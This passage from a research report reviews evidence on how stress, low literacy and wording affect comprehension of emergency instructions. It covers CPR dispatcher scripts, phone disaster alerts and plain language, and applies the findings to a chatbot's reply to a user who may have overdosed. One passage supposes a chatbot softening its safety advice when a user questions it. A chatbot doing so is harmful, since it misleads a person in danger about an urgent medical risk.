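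The results only partly support mind wandering as an explanation. About seven minutes into the lecture, the stressed participants were more likely to report that their minds were wandering. The groups did not clearly differ at the two later checks, yet it was mind wandering at the last check that was linked to lower scores. People who felt more anxious after the stress test also scored lower, but heart rate and cortisol were not clearly related to scores. The participants couldn't take notes, which made the lecture harder to follow than a message that stays on a screen.

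In *Acute stress impairs visual narrative comprehension in younger but not older adults*, Varkentin, Brich and colleagues (2026) examined a different part of comprehension, the ability to fill in what a story leaves out. Participants saw 24 three-panel picture stories, each with the middle panel blank. After a few seconds the story disappeared, and they judged whether a new picture showed the missing event. Rosa has a similar gap to fill, because the chatbot's reply never states the danger plainly.

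The study induced stress with six minutes of timed online puzzles and discouraging feedback. Among 203 younger adults, mostly students, the stressed group judged 92 percent of the pictures correctly and the control group 95 percent, a difference of less than one mistake in 24 stories. The paper reports an effect size of 0.22 standard deviations, but its test statistic implies about 0.4, and a reanalysis without unusually low or high scorers gives 0.36.

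Among 212 adults aged 60 to 85, both groups scored 84 percent. Varkentin and colleagues suggest that older people make up for slower processing by knowing more about how events usually unfold. A simpler explanation is that the older adults were less stressed. After the puzzles, they rated their stress at 37 out of 100 on average, about the same as the younger adults' rating before any puzzles. They also began with easier puzzles and had 11 seconds to view each story, compared with 9 for the younger adults.

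Other research on older adults is mixed. Mikneviciute and colleagues reviewed laboratory studies of people with an average age of at least 60. They found no sign that stress harms working memory in this group, but it did slightly reduce memory for events. An observational study of people aged 65 and over linked a stressful event in daily life to worse working memory, by about as much as six years of aging. Treating older users as protected from the effects of stress would be a mistake, particularly since the older adults in the picture-story study made more errors than the younger ones even without added stress.

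Varkentin and colleagues also asked people to rate their confidence in each answer. Stressed younger adults had a slightly lower confidence score, 10.64 against 10.87 on a 12-point scale, and stress made no difference among older adults. The score is hard to interpret because it mixes confidence with accuracy. A wrong answer gets 1 to 6 points and a right answer 7 to 12, so people who make more mistakes tend to score lower even if they feel just as sure. If a wrong answer typically scores seven or eight points less than a right one, three more errors in every hundred answers would produce the whole gap. A second statistical test of the gap was also indecisive. The study therefore doesn't show whether stressed people notice when they have misunderstood something, which matters because a user who doesn't notice has no reason to ask the chatbot to explain.

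The picture-story result may depend on how researchers test comprehension. *Does Stress Matter?* reports an online experiment in which 298 people described the missing part of a picture story in their own words. Stress had no effect on their answers, whatever their age or education. This is a serious counterexample because describing the missing event is arguably closer to real understanding than judging someone else's picture.

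The eye-tracking study *How do stress situations affect higher level text processing* (2025) comes closest to the problem of reading a message. It had 22 people read in their first language and 21 in their second. Stress made both groups less efficient at working out the grammar of sentences and at connecting one sentence with the next. The study is small, but it gives some reason to worry about the 32-word sentence on nausea in Rosa's reply, because readers have to remember the beginning until they reach the end to understand it.

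### Distressing medical news

Some evidence comes from hospital patients whose fear is real. *Advanced cancer patients' understanding of prognostic information* (Derry, Reid and Prigerson, 2019) describes a study in which cancer patients rated their anxiety before an appointment about scan results. Afterward, the patients and their clinicians each reported whether the scan had shown the disease getting worse, staying stable or improving. Patients who had been very anxious were less likely to agree with their clinician, as were those who had received bad news.

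The study can't show that anxiety caused the misunderstandings. Anxious patients may have been sicker or had more complicated results, and some patients may have understood bad news but not wanted to repeat it. The finding is striking because the question was so simple. Patients didn't have to recall a treatment plan, only whether the cancer had grown, and they had just come from a conversation about it.

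An experiment that Derry and colleagues review tested whether emotion itself affects comprehension. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to watch film clips that made them afraid, angry or sad, or a neutral clip, and then tracked their eyes as they read a real consent form for a clinical trial. Frightened and angry readers spent longer on the details of the procedure, but all three emotions made people less accurate about the benefits of the trial. Upset people may therefore misunderstand text on a screen even when they can take as long as they need to read it.

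Better delivery may not be enough either. Derry and colleagues report that training cancer doctors in communication made them more empathic and more attentive to patients, but did not improve patients' understanding of their prognosis. They recommend helping patients manage distress before the conversation, asking them to summarize what they heard, and giving them a written summary to read when they are calmer. A chatbot conversation already leaves a written record, but a person in danger can't wait until they are calmer to read it.

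### Thinking in a suicidal crisis

Researchers know much less about how people read when they are close to suicide. They can't ethically create a suicidal crisis in a laboratory, and they can hardly give a comprehension test to someone in a real one. The experiments in Shields and colleagues' meta-analysis excluded people with a known psychiatric disorder, and Morava and colleagues excluded anyone taking medication for depression or anxiety. The people most likely to receive a crisis message are therefore largely missing from the research on stress.

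The usual account of suicidal thinking comes from clinical work. The psychologist Edwin Shneidman called its typical state "constriction", a narrowing of attention in which a person sees only two options, unbearable pain or death. Later psychologists have studied related difficulties, including rigid thinking and trouble finding solutions to personal problems, mostly in patients tested after a suicide attempt or during a hospital stay. Depression, medication or the aftermath of the attempt may therefore explain part of the results. Constriction plausibly describes how someone might think in a crisis, but a writer can't use it to estimate how many sentences that person can follow.

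Asking for help may itself add some cognitive load. *Writing about a stressful experience can impair visual working memory* reports that people's memory for what they see can suffer after they write about something stressful. A user who has just typed out a very stressful experience is doing something similar, though the parallel is loose. The paper also notes that earlier experiments on writing about stress gave apparently conflicting results.

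### How far the findings apply to safety messages

Some differences between the laboratory and a real emergency suggest that the experiments underestimate the problem. The Trier test, a mock job interview, embarrasses volunteers but doesn't make them fear for their lives. Shields and colleagues rated each stressor from 0 to 4, where the Trier test scores 3 and only ordeals such as an hour of mock captivity score 4. Working memory impairment grew by about 0.13 standard deviations with each point. If the trend holds beyond the laboratory, a person who fears an overdose would lose more working memory than the averages suggest, but no experiment can confirm this. Volunteers are also usually healthy, rested and well educated, while Rosa is in pain and awake at one in the morning.

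Other differences may instead help the user. The lecture and the picture stories were unrelated to the source of the stress, whereas a safety message is about what frightens the reader. Shields, Sazma and colleagues (2017), in *The Effects of Acute Stress on Episodic Memory*, found that stress before or during learning generally impairs memory for the material, except when the material is relevant to the stressor and people encounter it very soon after the stress begins. Rosa might therefore remember "Don't take any more" better than she would a fact about food poisoning. The user can also scroll back, ask a question or show the screen to someone else.

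Two groups whose averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation overlap almost completely, so many stressed people outperform many calm ones. A company can't predict from the average whether a particular user will have no trouble or be unable to take in a single sentence, and it usually can't tell how stressed that user is.

Stress lowered participants' scores by 3 percentage points in the picture-story study and 12 in the lecture study. Guidroz and colleagues found that simplifying biomedical articles raised the share of correct answers by 14.6 points among people who were under no particular stress. These tests are too different for an exact comparison, but difficult wording seems likely to harm comprehension at least as much as stress does. A company can simplify its wording without knowing whether a user is stressed.

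### What this implies for wording

The following suggestions are inferences from the research on stress. Trials of emergency wording provide more direct evidence on some of them.

The most defensible suggestion is to reduce how many things readers must keep in mind and combine. Stress impaired performance most clearly on high-load tasks, and little or not at all on easy ones. In the picture-story study, younger adults also made more mistakes on stories with several storylines than on stories with one. Rosa's original reply covers a dosing limit, the causes of nausea, the limits of general information, self-harm and a medical emergency. The shorter version in the first section contains only one message, that she may have taken a dangerous amount and should call 911.

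A message should also state its conclusion so that the reader doesn't have to infer it. For example, "You may have taken a dangerous amount" states the danger that "recommended limits may have been exceeded" only implies. The evidence for this recommendation is weaker, because stress had only a small effect on inference in one study and none in another. But stating the conclusion adds only a few words and would also help readers who are calm.

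It probably also makes sense to keep the phone number visible while the user dials and to put the action near the top, since anxious people may stop paying attention. This is a guess, because neither the lecture study nor the consent-form study tested the order of information.

None of this shows what a chatbot should do when it suspects two dangers at once. It could tell Rosa to call 911 about the tablets and ask in its next message whether she wants to die. This would give her less to deal with at once, but if she closed the app after the first message, she would never see the question or the 988 number.

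## What wording works in emergency instructions and public alerts

In trials of emergency wording, researchers give people different versions of a message and record what they do, or what they say they would do. Most of these trials test dispatchers' phone instructions or the text alerts authorities send during disasters. None tested AI safety messages.

### "Push as hard as you can"

When someone's heart stops, a bystander can keep blood moving with cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which mainly means pressing hard and fast on the middle of the chest. Dispatchers talk untrained callers through it. Researchers can test a dispatcher's script by having volunteers follow it on a manikin that records the depth of every push, which is more reliable than asking them whether they understood.

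*Instructions to "push as hard as you can" improve average chest compression depth* (2008) pooled two randomized trials with 332 records. People told to "push down firmly" 2 inches (about 50 mm) reached an average depth of 29.7 mm, while those told to "push as hard as you can" reached 36.4 mm. The median share of compressions at the correct depth rose from under 1 percent to 32 percent, and people pushed just as fast and released the chest just as fully. The scripts also differed in smaller ways, so the phrase may not explain all of the improvement.

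A later British trial compared three ways of saying how hard to push. According to its registration, ISRCTN's *Dispatcher resuscitation terminology study* (2017), adults with no recent CPR training pressed on a manikin for two minutes after hearing one of the three. *Interventions to optimize dispatcher-assisted CPR instructions* (Dainty, Debaty and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for the trial's 330 participants. The average depth was 35.4 mm for "approximately 5 cm", 40.9 mm for "at least 5 cm" and 46.8 mm for "hard and fast", so replacing "approximately" with "at least" alone added more than 5 mm.

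The number "5 cm" seems to have so little effect because people can't turn it into a movement. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive limitations in depth estimation for dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, asked 100 adults in Seoul to draw a line 50 mm long. Only a quarter came within 5 mm, and about as many did when pressing a plate down 50 mm. On a manikin they averaged 44.5 mm, and looking at a printed 50 mm line made no real difference. Because "5 cm" is short and familiar, a readability formula would not rate it as difficult.

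A small Austrian trial, *"Push as hard as you can" instruction for telephone cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (2014), found no benefit from the vaguer wording. Two groups of 13 people did chest compressions for ten minutes and reached similar depths, 46.1 mm when told to "push as hard as you can" and 44.1 mm when told to "push down firmly 5 cm". The uncertainty range for the difference runs from 6.9 mm shallower to 10.8 mm deeper with the vaguer wording. That range includes the gain found in the 2008 study, so the trial is too small to contradict it.

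Some evidence also comes from real emergencies. In 2018, Singapore's dispatch center simplified its CPR instruction from "push 100 times a minute 5 cm deep" to "push hard and fast". *Simplified instructional phrasing in dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (2021) compares calls from before and after the change. Dainty and colleagues report that the average time from the start of the call to the first push fell from 239 to 219 seconds. When dispatchers kept to the script, callers began pushing 28 seconds after the new instruction, compared with 37 seconds after the old one. These callers were presumably frightened, unlike most volunteers in a simulation. But other things may have changed between the two periods, and these results measure how soon people pushed, not how well.

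Forceful, inexact wording suits CPR because people nearly always push too lightly. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that they do so even when told to push hard, and that injuries from CPR are rarely fatal. Advice about medicines has no such margin for error. "Take as few as you can" would leave Rosa guessing, and a wrong guess could kill her. But advice about medicines can still follow CPR instructions in asking only for things a person can do without estimating, such as "Don't take any more."

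### What happens when instructions get shorter

*Simplified dispatch-assisted CPR instructions outperform standard protocol* (2007) describes a trial, with 117 participants, of a whole script shortened to get people started on CPR sooner. Chen, Ko and colleagues (2019) included it in their review of 42 studies, *Interventions to improve the quality of bystander cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, along with a similar 2014 trial with 75 participants.

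| Result | 2007, standard | 2007, simplified | 2014, standard | 2014, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds before the first push | 78.6 | 60.9 | 123 | 99 |
| Average depth (mm) | 29.7 | 35.6 | 25 | 32 |
| Correct hand position | 84% | 35% | 86% | 63% |

In both trials, people with the simplified script started sooner and pushed deeper, but more often put their hands in the wrong place. The word "outperform" in the first study's title therefore somewhat overstates the result, since pushing sooner and deeper may do little good in the wrong place.

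A script can fix this problem with a few well-chosen words. In a Norwegian trial that Chen and colleagues include, one script used the patient's arm and nipple line to show callers where to press. Nobody who heard it pressed on the abdomen, compared with 28 percent of those who heard wording based on European recommendations. A Danish trial changed the wording on position, depth and speed all at once. People began 7 seconds sooner, pushed deeper, and found the right position in 61 percent of cases. (The two reviews disagree about the figure for the standard script, giving 23 and 36 percent, but the new script did better either way.)

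Other cuts do no apparent harm. When researchers dropped the instruction to remove the patient's clothing, people started CPR 30 seconds sooner, at 79 seconds rather than 109, with no measurable loss of quality. Instructions about clothing and hand position both seem reasonable to include, and it would be hard to know without a trial which one a script can omit.

Emphasis doesn't seem to make up for lost detail. In another Austrian trial, one group heard the 5 cm instruction repeated every 20 seconds, one was told that it was "very important", and one got both. The two groups told that it was very important averaged 20 and 22 mm, while the group that heard the plain instruction once averaged 43 mm. With only eight people in each group, these figures don't show that emphasis does harm, but they give no reason to think it helps. Chen and colleagues describe the overall quality as similar.

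Speed can also be a misleading measure of success. In a German CPR trial with 58 people, those given no instructions began chest compressions after 25 seconds, compared with 55 seconds for people told to give only compressions and 101 seconds for people told to give rescue breaths as well. But the uninstructed group spent 273 seconds of the test not doing compressions, compared with 100 seconds for the compression-only group. Similarly, a chatbot user who acts immediately on a very short message may be doing the wrong thing.

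The most consequential cut to emergency instructions removed part of the task. Dainty and colleagues describe an Australian study of 3,122 cardiac arrests before and after dispatchers changed their CPR instructions. Dispatchers stopped asking callers to begin with two rescue breaths and had them give far more compressions between breaths. The share of patients who received bystander CPR rose from 45 to 55 percent. Among patients who received bystander CPR and had a heart rhythm that responds to electric shocks, survival to hospital discharge rose from 21 to 29 percent. The new instructions changed the treatment as well as the message, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from having less to explain.

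### When extra words help

Longer wording can save time. Hölzing, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2023), in *Potential to enhance telephone cardiopulmonary resuscitation with improved instructions*, studied a German script with the question "Is he/she breathing normally?" and replaced it with "When you tilt the head backward, does the chest rise and fall?" The new question is three times as long, but it tells callers what to do and what to look for.

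With the new question, 93 percent of people checked for breathing, compared with 64 percent with the old one. They checked for about four seconds on average rather than one, and 70 percent tilted the head, which nobody did with the old question. They also began CPR sooner, after 80 seconds rather than 95, although the researchers had expected the longer question to delay it.

This result is promising but weak. The analysis included only 41 simulations, and the researchers did not assign people to a script at random. The first 20 simulations used the old question and the later ones used the new one, so the physician playing the dispatcher may have become quicker with practice. The second group also pushed deeper, although that part of the script had not changed. Hölzing and colleagues think this difference could be due to chance or could mean that the groups differed from the start.

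The way a dispatcher proposes CPR may matter too. In *'We're going to do CPR'*, Riou, Ball and colleagues (2018) analyzed 424 real emergency calls. Callers agreed 43 percent of the time when the dispatcher asked "do you want to do CPR?", 84 percent when the dispatcher said "we need to do CPR", and 97 percent when the dispatcher said "we are going to do CPR". Dispatchers may be more likely to ask what callers want when the callers already sound reluctant, which could explain some of the gap. Still, the result is evidence against phrases such as "I encourage you to consider contacting", which appears in the stiffer of the two invented crisis messages in the section on readability formulas.

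### The warning response model

A caller already knows there is an emergency, but a phone alert reaches people who may be cooking dinner, so it has to persuade them that something is wrong. *Designing Effective Tsunami Messages* (Sutton, Vos and colleagues, 2018) explains this process using disaster researcher Dennis Mileti's warning response model. People have to understand the warning, believe it, and personalize it, which means recognizing that the danger applies to them, before they decide what to do.

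People who receive an alert look for confirmation before they act. They might check the news, call a relative or see whether the neighbors are leaving. Researchers call this milling. It is a sensible response to a surprising message, but it takes time that people may need to escape, so reducing it is a major aim of alert design.

According to the model, an alert should state the hazard, the location, what to do, the time, and the source. It should also be specific, consistent, clear and accurate, and sound certain even when the situation is uncertain. This last piece of advice is hard for a chatbot to follow honestly when it doesn't know how many tablets Rosa took. One way is to express doubt about the danger but not about the action, as in "You may have taken a dangerous amount. Call 911 now."

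### Short alerts against long ones

Sutton and colleagues tested the model with 401 people, nearly all from California. Participants imagined being on vacation on the coast when their phone showed one of four tsunami warnings. The first was a long message that the US National Weather Service had sent in 2011. The second was a revised version of about 300 words that named the towns at risk and told people to get at least 50 feet up. The third split the revised content into eleven short messages. The last fit all five kinds of content into 140 characters, with the instruction "EVACUATE COASTAL AREAS" followed by the names of three counties.

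People rated their understanding of the short message at 4.27 out of 6, clearly below the 4.73 for the original, 4.82 for the sequence and 4.95 for the revised version. They also found it less helpful than the revised version for deciding what to do (4.41 against 5.06). The short message did include guidance, but a visitor can't tell from "evacuate" where to go or how far, so an alert can include every item on the list and still omit information people need.

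The message type did not clearly affect whether people felt personally at risk or intended to seek confirmation before acting. The revised version did not clearly do better than the original, so most of the measurable effect came from the short message performing poorly.

These ratings show how well participants thought they understood the risks, what to do and when to do it, but nobody checked whether they were right. The revised message puts the instruction to reach high ground near the end of a 48-word sentence, so its high rating may show that people felt well informed rather than that they found it easy to follow. Guidroz and colleagues' study of simplified text showed that readers can feel more confident without understanding more.

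*Milling and Public Warnings* (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2018) is more favorable to long messages. In its experiment, longer alerts made people less inclined to search for confirmation (milling), and this would shorten the delay before they act. Sutton and colleagues note that the experiment was about a nuclear device. Both studies found that more information helps people understand and decide, but their findings on milling differ. Both measured what people expected to do rather than what they did.

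In *Assessing Risk Following a Wireless Emergency Alert* (2016), participants imagined driving through an unfamiliar part of the United States and received a tornado alert as text alone, or with a map of the warning area, a radar image or both. The images made no difference to how dangerous they thought the storm was, how likely they were to contact a loved one, or how long they took to decide. The wording didn't change, so the experiment doesn't show that a short text is enough. It does suggest that more information isn't automatically useful, especially if people can't relate it to their own position, as a driver in an unfamiliar region might struggle to do with a map.

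### What real alerts leave out

Olson, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts*, checked 6,080 alerts that US authorities sent to phones between 2012 and 2022 for the five kinds of content. Only 8.5 percent had all of them. The system originally limited alerts to 90 characters and later allowed 360. A presentation by Olson, also called *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts*, compares the two lengths:

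| Content | Alerts of up to 90 characters | Alerts of up to 360 characters |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 81.2% | 91.5% |
| Name of the hazard | 70.3% | 80.6% |
| What to do | 64.0% | 88.0% |
| Time | 32.8% | 53.5% |
| Source | 26.6% | 52.1% |
| All five | 2.9% | 21.1% |

More than a third of the shorter alerts gave no guidance, so they could frighten people without telling them how to stay safe. The extra space in the longer alerts helped, but nearly four in five were still incomplete, so writers evidently need a checklist as well as more space. These figures exclude weather service messages and alerts about missing people, among others.

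The way an alert presents its content probably matters, as well as whether the content is complete. *The Complete Message is the Best Message*, a 2025 experiment by Sutton, Olson and colleagues, tested alerts about five hazards, including blackouts, heavy snow and chemical releases. The alerts were either incomplete in the usual style, complete in the usual style, or complete and written with the Warning Lexicon, a set of standard contents and steps for composing a message. The Warning Lexicon alerts did better than both other kinds on understanding, belief and self-efficacy, which is people's confidence that they can do what the message asks.

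People who receive alerts seem to have similar priorities. Smith, Grant and Thomas (2022), in *Testing the public's response to receiving severe flood warnings*, ran workshops with 80 students and staff at a British university. The researchers asked them what an emergency alert should contain before showing them simulated flood alerts. Participants most often mentioned direct instructions, and they prioritized the hazard's location over its severity or duration. They also worried about whether a mass message was genuine but could not agree on what would prove it. Their average age was 26, and few had a disability, so the workshops provide little evidence about older or disabled readers.

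### Does urgency excuse jargon?

People facing a serious threat may be willing to work harder at difficult text, so jargon might do less harm in an emergency than elsewhere. Shulman and Bullock (2020), in *Don't dumb it down*, tested this with 393 people in the United States during the early COVID-19 lockdowns. Each person read about COVID-19, flood risk or federal emergency policy. Half the texts contained jargon, which the other half replaced with simpler terms or explanations, including 20 substitutions in the main passage. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how easy the text felt to read.

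Jargon lowered the ratings by 0.74 points for the policy text and 0.47 for the flood text, but had no detectable effect for the COVID-19 text. Shulman and Bullock conclude that experts may not need to avoid jargon in a crisis, because people are motivated enough to work through the jargon.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The contrast between COVID-19 and policy was clear, but the contrast between COVID-19 and flooding fell just short of statistical significance. People had also been hearing about the virus every day, so its vocabulary may have become familiar while the language of flood risk had not. That familiarity, rather than urgency, could explain the result. Rosa is highly motivated, but she has not been hearing "dosing guidance" every day.

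The study also measured how easy the text felt, not whether people understood it. Motivated readers can reread a sentence and still not understand a word they have never learned. Someone in acute danger may be more willing to make an effort but have less working memory available. Participants were reading an online survey about a threat to the whole country, which is very different from reading a reply about tablets they have just swallowed.

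### Brevity and completeness

The CPR trials seem to favor short messages and the alert studies long ones. Differences in what people already know explain much of this conflict. Someone on the phone to an ambulance dispatcher knows who is speaking, where the patient is and that something is badly wrong. They need only guidance, which can take just a few words. Someone who gets an unexpected alert may know none of this, so the alert may need to be longer to include it.

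Word count is therefore a poor guide to how well an instruction works. Removing a compression depth that nobody could judge improved CPR, and removing the step about clothing saved half a minute. But hand position got worse in both trials of simplified scripts, and the extra words needed to explain the head tilt seem to have been worthwhile. When shortening a message, a writer should check whether the reader could still act correctly without each phrase.

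Rosa's situation is between that of the caller and that of the person who gets an alert. She knows the message comes from a chatbot and is about her, but she doesn't know how much danger she is in, so the reply has to tell her that as well as what to do.

The shorter reply in the first section does this in 22 words, about the same length as the tsunami alert that people found hardest to understand. But the alert's "Evacuate" leaves people to work out a route, while the reply's "Call 911 now" connects Rosa to someone who can ask about the tablets and tell her what to do next. A very short message is safest when its one instruction connects the reader to a person who can give further guidance.

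### Dispatchers, alerts and chatbots

Unlike a chatbot, a dispatcher gives instructions one at a time, by voice, and can hear whether the caller is following. A chatbot usually can't tell whether Rosa has called anyone or put the phone down and gone to bed. The manikin studies also tested people who were helping someone else, whereas Rosa is the patient and feels sick.

The evidence is thin in places. Dainty and colleagues conclude that high-quality clinical research on dispatchers' instructions is lacking, and just over half of the 31 studies they reviewed were simulations. Those simulations recorded what people did with a manikin, but the alert experiments mostly recorded ratings and intentions. People who say they would leave immediately may not do so when an alert arrives at night and their children are asleep.

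Unlike a phone alert, a chatbot can answer questions. A user who wants confirmation can ask "are you sure?" in the same conversation, so some milling may happen there instead of on a search engine or with a friend. This could save time if the chatbot repeats the instruction plainly, but it could waste time or do harm if the chatbot softens its advice when the user pushes back. Under the warning response model, messages should be consistent with each other, and a chatbot that writes each reply anew may not achieve this.

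Being able to reply also makes it possible to send the essential instruction first and the details afterward. The tsunami experiment modestly supports this, since people rated eleven short messages about as highly as one long one. But Sutton and colleagues did not test what happens when some of the messages are missing, so the first message has to be safe to act on by itself.

Continued coaching may also help, though it has drawbacks. *Quality of dispatch-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation by lay rescuers following a standard protocol*, a Japanese simulation study, suggests that giving people a target depth or telling them to "push hard" is not enough, and that dispatchers may need to keep urging them to push harder. In a Korean trial, such encouragement improved the speed of compressions but not their depth. A Norwegian trial compared a standard script with one in which the dispatcher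 set up the speakerphone, had the caller clear away obstacles, and then gave instructions throughout. People with continuous instructions took a minute longer to start, but then paused for only 12 seconds in total, compared with 64 for the others. A chatbot could also keep coaching a user while they wait for help, but it should ask them to call for help before setting anything up.

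## Low literacy and the evidence for plain language

Stress makes reading temporarily harder, but about a quarter of adults in developed countries read poorly even when calm. The usual remedy is plain language. There is fairly good evidence that it helps ordinary readers, but much less evidence about its effect on weak readers.

### How many adults read poorly

The best figures come from the Survey of Adult Skills, whose latest round tested about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, published the results in December 2024. Literacy scores run from 0 to 500 and fall into six levels, from "below Level 1" to Level 5. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* puts 26 percent of adults at Level 1 or below. The share ranges from 10 percent in Japan to 53 percent in Chile.

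According to the OECD's *Survey of Adult Skills 2023* (2024), people at Level 1 can understand short texts and organized lists, and find specific information in them if the text clearly points to it. People below Level 1 can at best understand short, simple sentences. Singapore's Institute for Adult Learning describes the tasks below Level 1 as finding one fact in a brief text on a familiar topic, with hardly any competing information.

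The chatbot's first reply to Rosa would be hard for someone at Level 1, because it doesn't point clearly to what matters and its only instruction depends on an "if". The OECD describes conditional information as appearing frequently in Level 4 tasks, and only about 12 percent of adults reach that level. Those tasks involve texts of several pages, so a single "if" in a chat doesn't demand Level 4 skills, but "Call 911 now" gives the instruction without a condition.

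Weak arithmetic can also make safety messages hard to follow. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*, a later analysis of the same survey, classes adults as low-skilled if they are at or below Level 1 in either literacy or numeracy. This group makes up 31 percent of adults on average and 37 percent in the United States. They typically struggle with simple instructions, basic forms, and calculations with whole numbers and common measures. Following a caveat such as "no more than eight tablets in 24 hours" requires this kind of calculation. In England, New Zealand and the United States, low-skilled adults are further behind in numeracy than in literacy, so a user there may read the caveat correctly and still get the sum wrong.

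Education is only a rough guide to who will struggle. The OECD reports that 61 percent of adults who didn't finish upper secondary school fall below Level 2, but so do 13 percent of those with a college-level qualification.

Guidroz and colleagues repeat a common claim that over half of American adults read below the sixth-grade level. The survey can't confirm this because its levels don't correspond to US school grades. If the claim is true, the usual sixth-grade target for health information is too hard for those adults.

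### How weak readers get through a text

The survey also included a simpler test, in which people saw one sentence at a time and judged whether it made sense. The OECD's *Do countries face different low-skill challenges?* reports that people at Level 1 took about six seconds per sentence, compared with four for the best readers. Someone in the middle of Level 1 got about nine sentences in ten right, while the weakest readers got about half right, no better than guessing.

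Most weak readers can therefore understand an ordinary sentence, but slowly and not every time. Someone who understands nine sentences in ten would read a ten-sentence reply without a mistake only about a third of the time, if mistakes fell at random. Mistakes probably cluster on the harder sentences, so this is a simplification, but it shows how small failures add up in a long message.

The OECD explains the slowness in terms of working memory. Fluent readers recognize words automatically, with little effort. Weak readers use working memory to decode words, which leaves less for understanding them. Stress also seems to reduce working memory on demanding tasks, so a weak reader who is frightened may have even less left for understanding, though this is an inference from two separate lines of research.

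The OECD divides adults with low literacy skills into four groups of roughly equal size, according to whether they took more or less than 5.5 seconds per sentence and whether they made at least two mistakes. "Effortful" readers are slow but accurate, and "struggling" readers are slow and inaccurate. "Fluent" readers are quick and accurate with single sentences despite their low overall skills. "Surface" readers, who are especially common in the United States, are quick but inaccurate. The data can't show whether surface readers were guessing, losing interest or simply reading too fast. They are a concern for writers of safety messages because someone who quickly misreads a message may feel no need to reread it.

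Single sentences are weak evidence of how people handle a whole screen. In the 2000s, usability researchers watched weak readers use websites and reported that they often read word by word, while good readers scan for the part they want. Weak readers can't easily tell in advance which part matters. They tend to skip passages that look dense, and they may stop as soon as something seems to answer their question. In Rosa's reply, they could easily stop at the remark that many causes of nausea are not serious.

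### Reading in a second language

Among adults with low skills, the typical native speaker took 5.4 seconds per sentence in the OECD's test and the typical non-native speaker took 7.5. The slowest quarter of non-native speakers took about 11 seconds or more. These figures leave out the people who knew the language least, because they couldn't take the test.

Many of these people read well in another language. Interviewers gave people who couldn't manage the main survey a short questionnaire, available in 43 languages. Of this group, 91 percent were born abroad, and in the OECD's analysis, 31 percent had at least a post-secondary qualification. A good translation would probably help a recent immigrant with a degree more than shorter English words would.

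Chatbots are unusually good at understanding imperfect language, but their replies can still be hard to understand. Teng (2026), in *Foreign Domestic Workers' Perspectives on an LLM-Based Emotional Support tool*, interviewed seven migrant women in Singapore who had tried a supportive chatbot. Four said they could communicate with it in limited English. One was surprised that she could type very little and "it can reply a long long thing that is correct." Another had trouble with the vocabulary in its replies, and three felt more comfortable in their own languages. The developers had instructed the chatbot to decline medical, legal and financial questions, but the study doesn't report whether any of the women received a refusal or what they thought of it.

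A company could have its chatbot give safety messages in the user's first language when it can identify that language from the conversation. Someone who types in broken English may not know the chatbot can do this, so it would have to offer.

### What plain language means

ISO 24495-1, an international standard from 2023, defines a text as plain language if its wording, structure and design are so clear that the intended readers can easily find what they need, understand what they find, and use that information. Its four principles are that a text should be relevant, findable, understandable and usable.

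A relevant text gives readers what they need, so the writer must first work out who they are and what they are trying to do. Rosa needs to know whether she is in danger, and she can't learn that from general information about nausea. Making information findable mostly means putting the instruction first in a short reply, and in a long answer it might mean giving it its own line or heading.

Familiar words and clear sentences make a text understandable, and readability formulas measure only a small part of this. A usable text lets people act on what they have understood, for instance by giving the number to call. Under the standard, writers should also evaluate the text with readers, because a writer can't reliably judge from the page whether people can use it.

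Because plain language is defined by its "intended readers", what counts as plain depends on the audience. A warning for pharmacists can be in plain language and still contain the names of drugs. If a company shows one crisis message to every user, the message cannot rely on specialist terms, because its intended readers include people at Level 1. Färber, Aghdam and colleagues (2025), in *SimplifyMyText*, distinguish plain language from "easy language", a more simplified form for people with cognitive or reading disabilities. Easy Read is one version of easy language.

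### Does plain rewriting improve comprehension?

The largest relevant experiment is the one in which Guidroz and colleagues gave people passages that a Google model had simplified. The gain of 3.9 percentage points amounts to about one more correct answer in every 26 questions, and the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 6.3 points. It varied a great deal by subject:

| Subject of the passages | Gain in correct answers (percentage points) |
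|---|---|
| Biomedical research | 14.6 |
| Finance | 5.5 |
| Aerospace and computing | 3.8 |
| Law | 3.5 |
| Biology; literature and philosophy | No improvement reported |

Simplification tended to help most with questions that few people could answer from the original text. Rewriting a text that most readers already understand may therefore achieve little. Simplifying a caveat about drug interactions would probably help readers much more than simplifying "Sorry, I can't help with that."

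Half the groups had to answer without looking back at the passage. Their scores were up to nine points lower, but simplification still improved them by about four points. This is encouraging for safety messages because a user may have to look away from the chat to make a call or read a medicine packet.

The trial also measured perceived effort with a single question about how easy it was to answer from the text. Simplification improved the rating by 0.33 on a five-point scale. The effect is clear, but a single question is a crude measure of cognitive load.

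Simplifying a text can make it longer. The biggest gain, 38 points, was on a question about a lung disease passage that grew from 90 words to 115, largely because the model added explanations of terms such as "emphysema" and "fibrosis".

The main weakness of Guidroz and colleagues' trial for this report is its sample. Two-thirds of participants were extremely confident in their English, and only 3 percent had not finished high school or preferred not to give their education. Weak readers might gain more than these participants did, because scores improved most on the hardest questions. But they might gain less if the simplified text is still too hard for them. The simplified lung passage, for example, still contains "immunomodulatory factors", which it explains as "substances that control the immune system".

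Paying people to complete the survey may also have encouraged them to hurry, whereas a user who wants to know whether a tablet is safe has a strong reason to read carefully.

### Can models write to a set level?

A chatbot instructed to write at a sixth-grade level may not do so. *RepQA* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025; also titled *RephQA*) gave 25 models this instruction and asked them 533 health questions. On questions that asked for advice, only three models came within half a grade of the target. OpenAI's o4-mini averaged grade 3.1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged grade 9.0.

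The paper describes the models' writing as often too complex, but its results show that most of them wrote too simply. On the advice questions, 18 of the 25 models wrote below grade 6. Models that write too formally by default can therefore overcorrect when a developer asks for simple text. In a smaller test with targets from grade 6 to grade 15, four models generally made the text harder when asked to, but not hard enough. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may be more precise.

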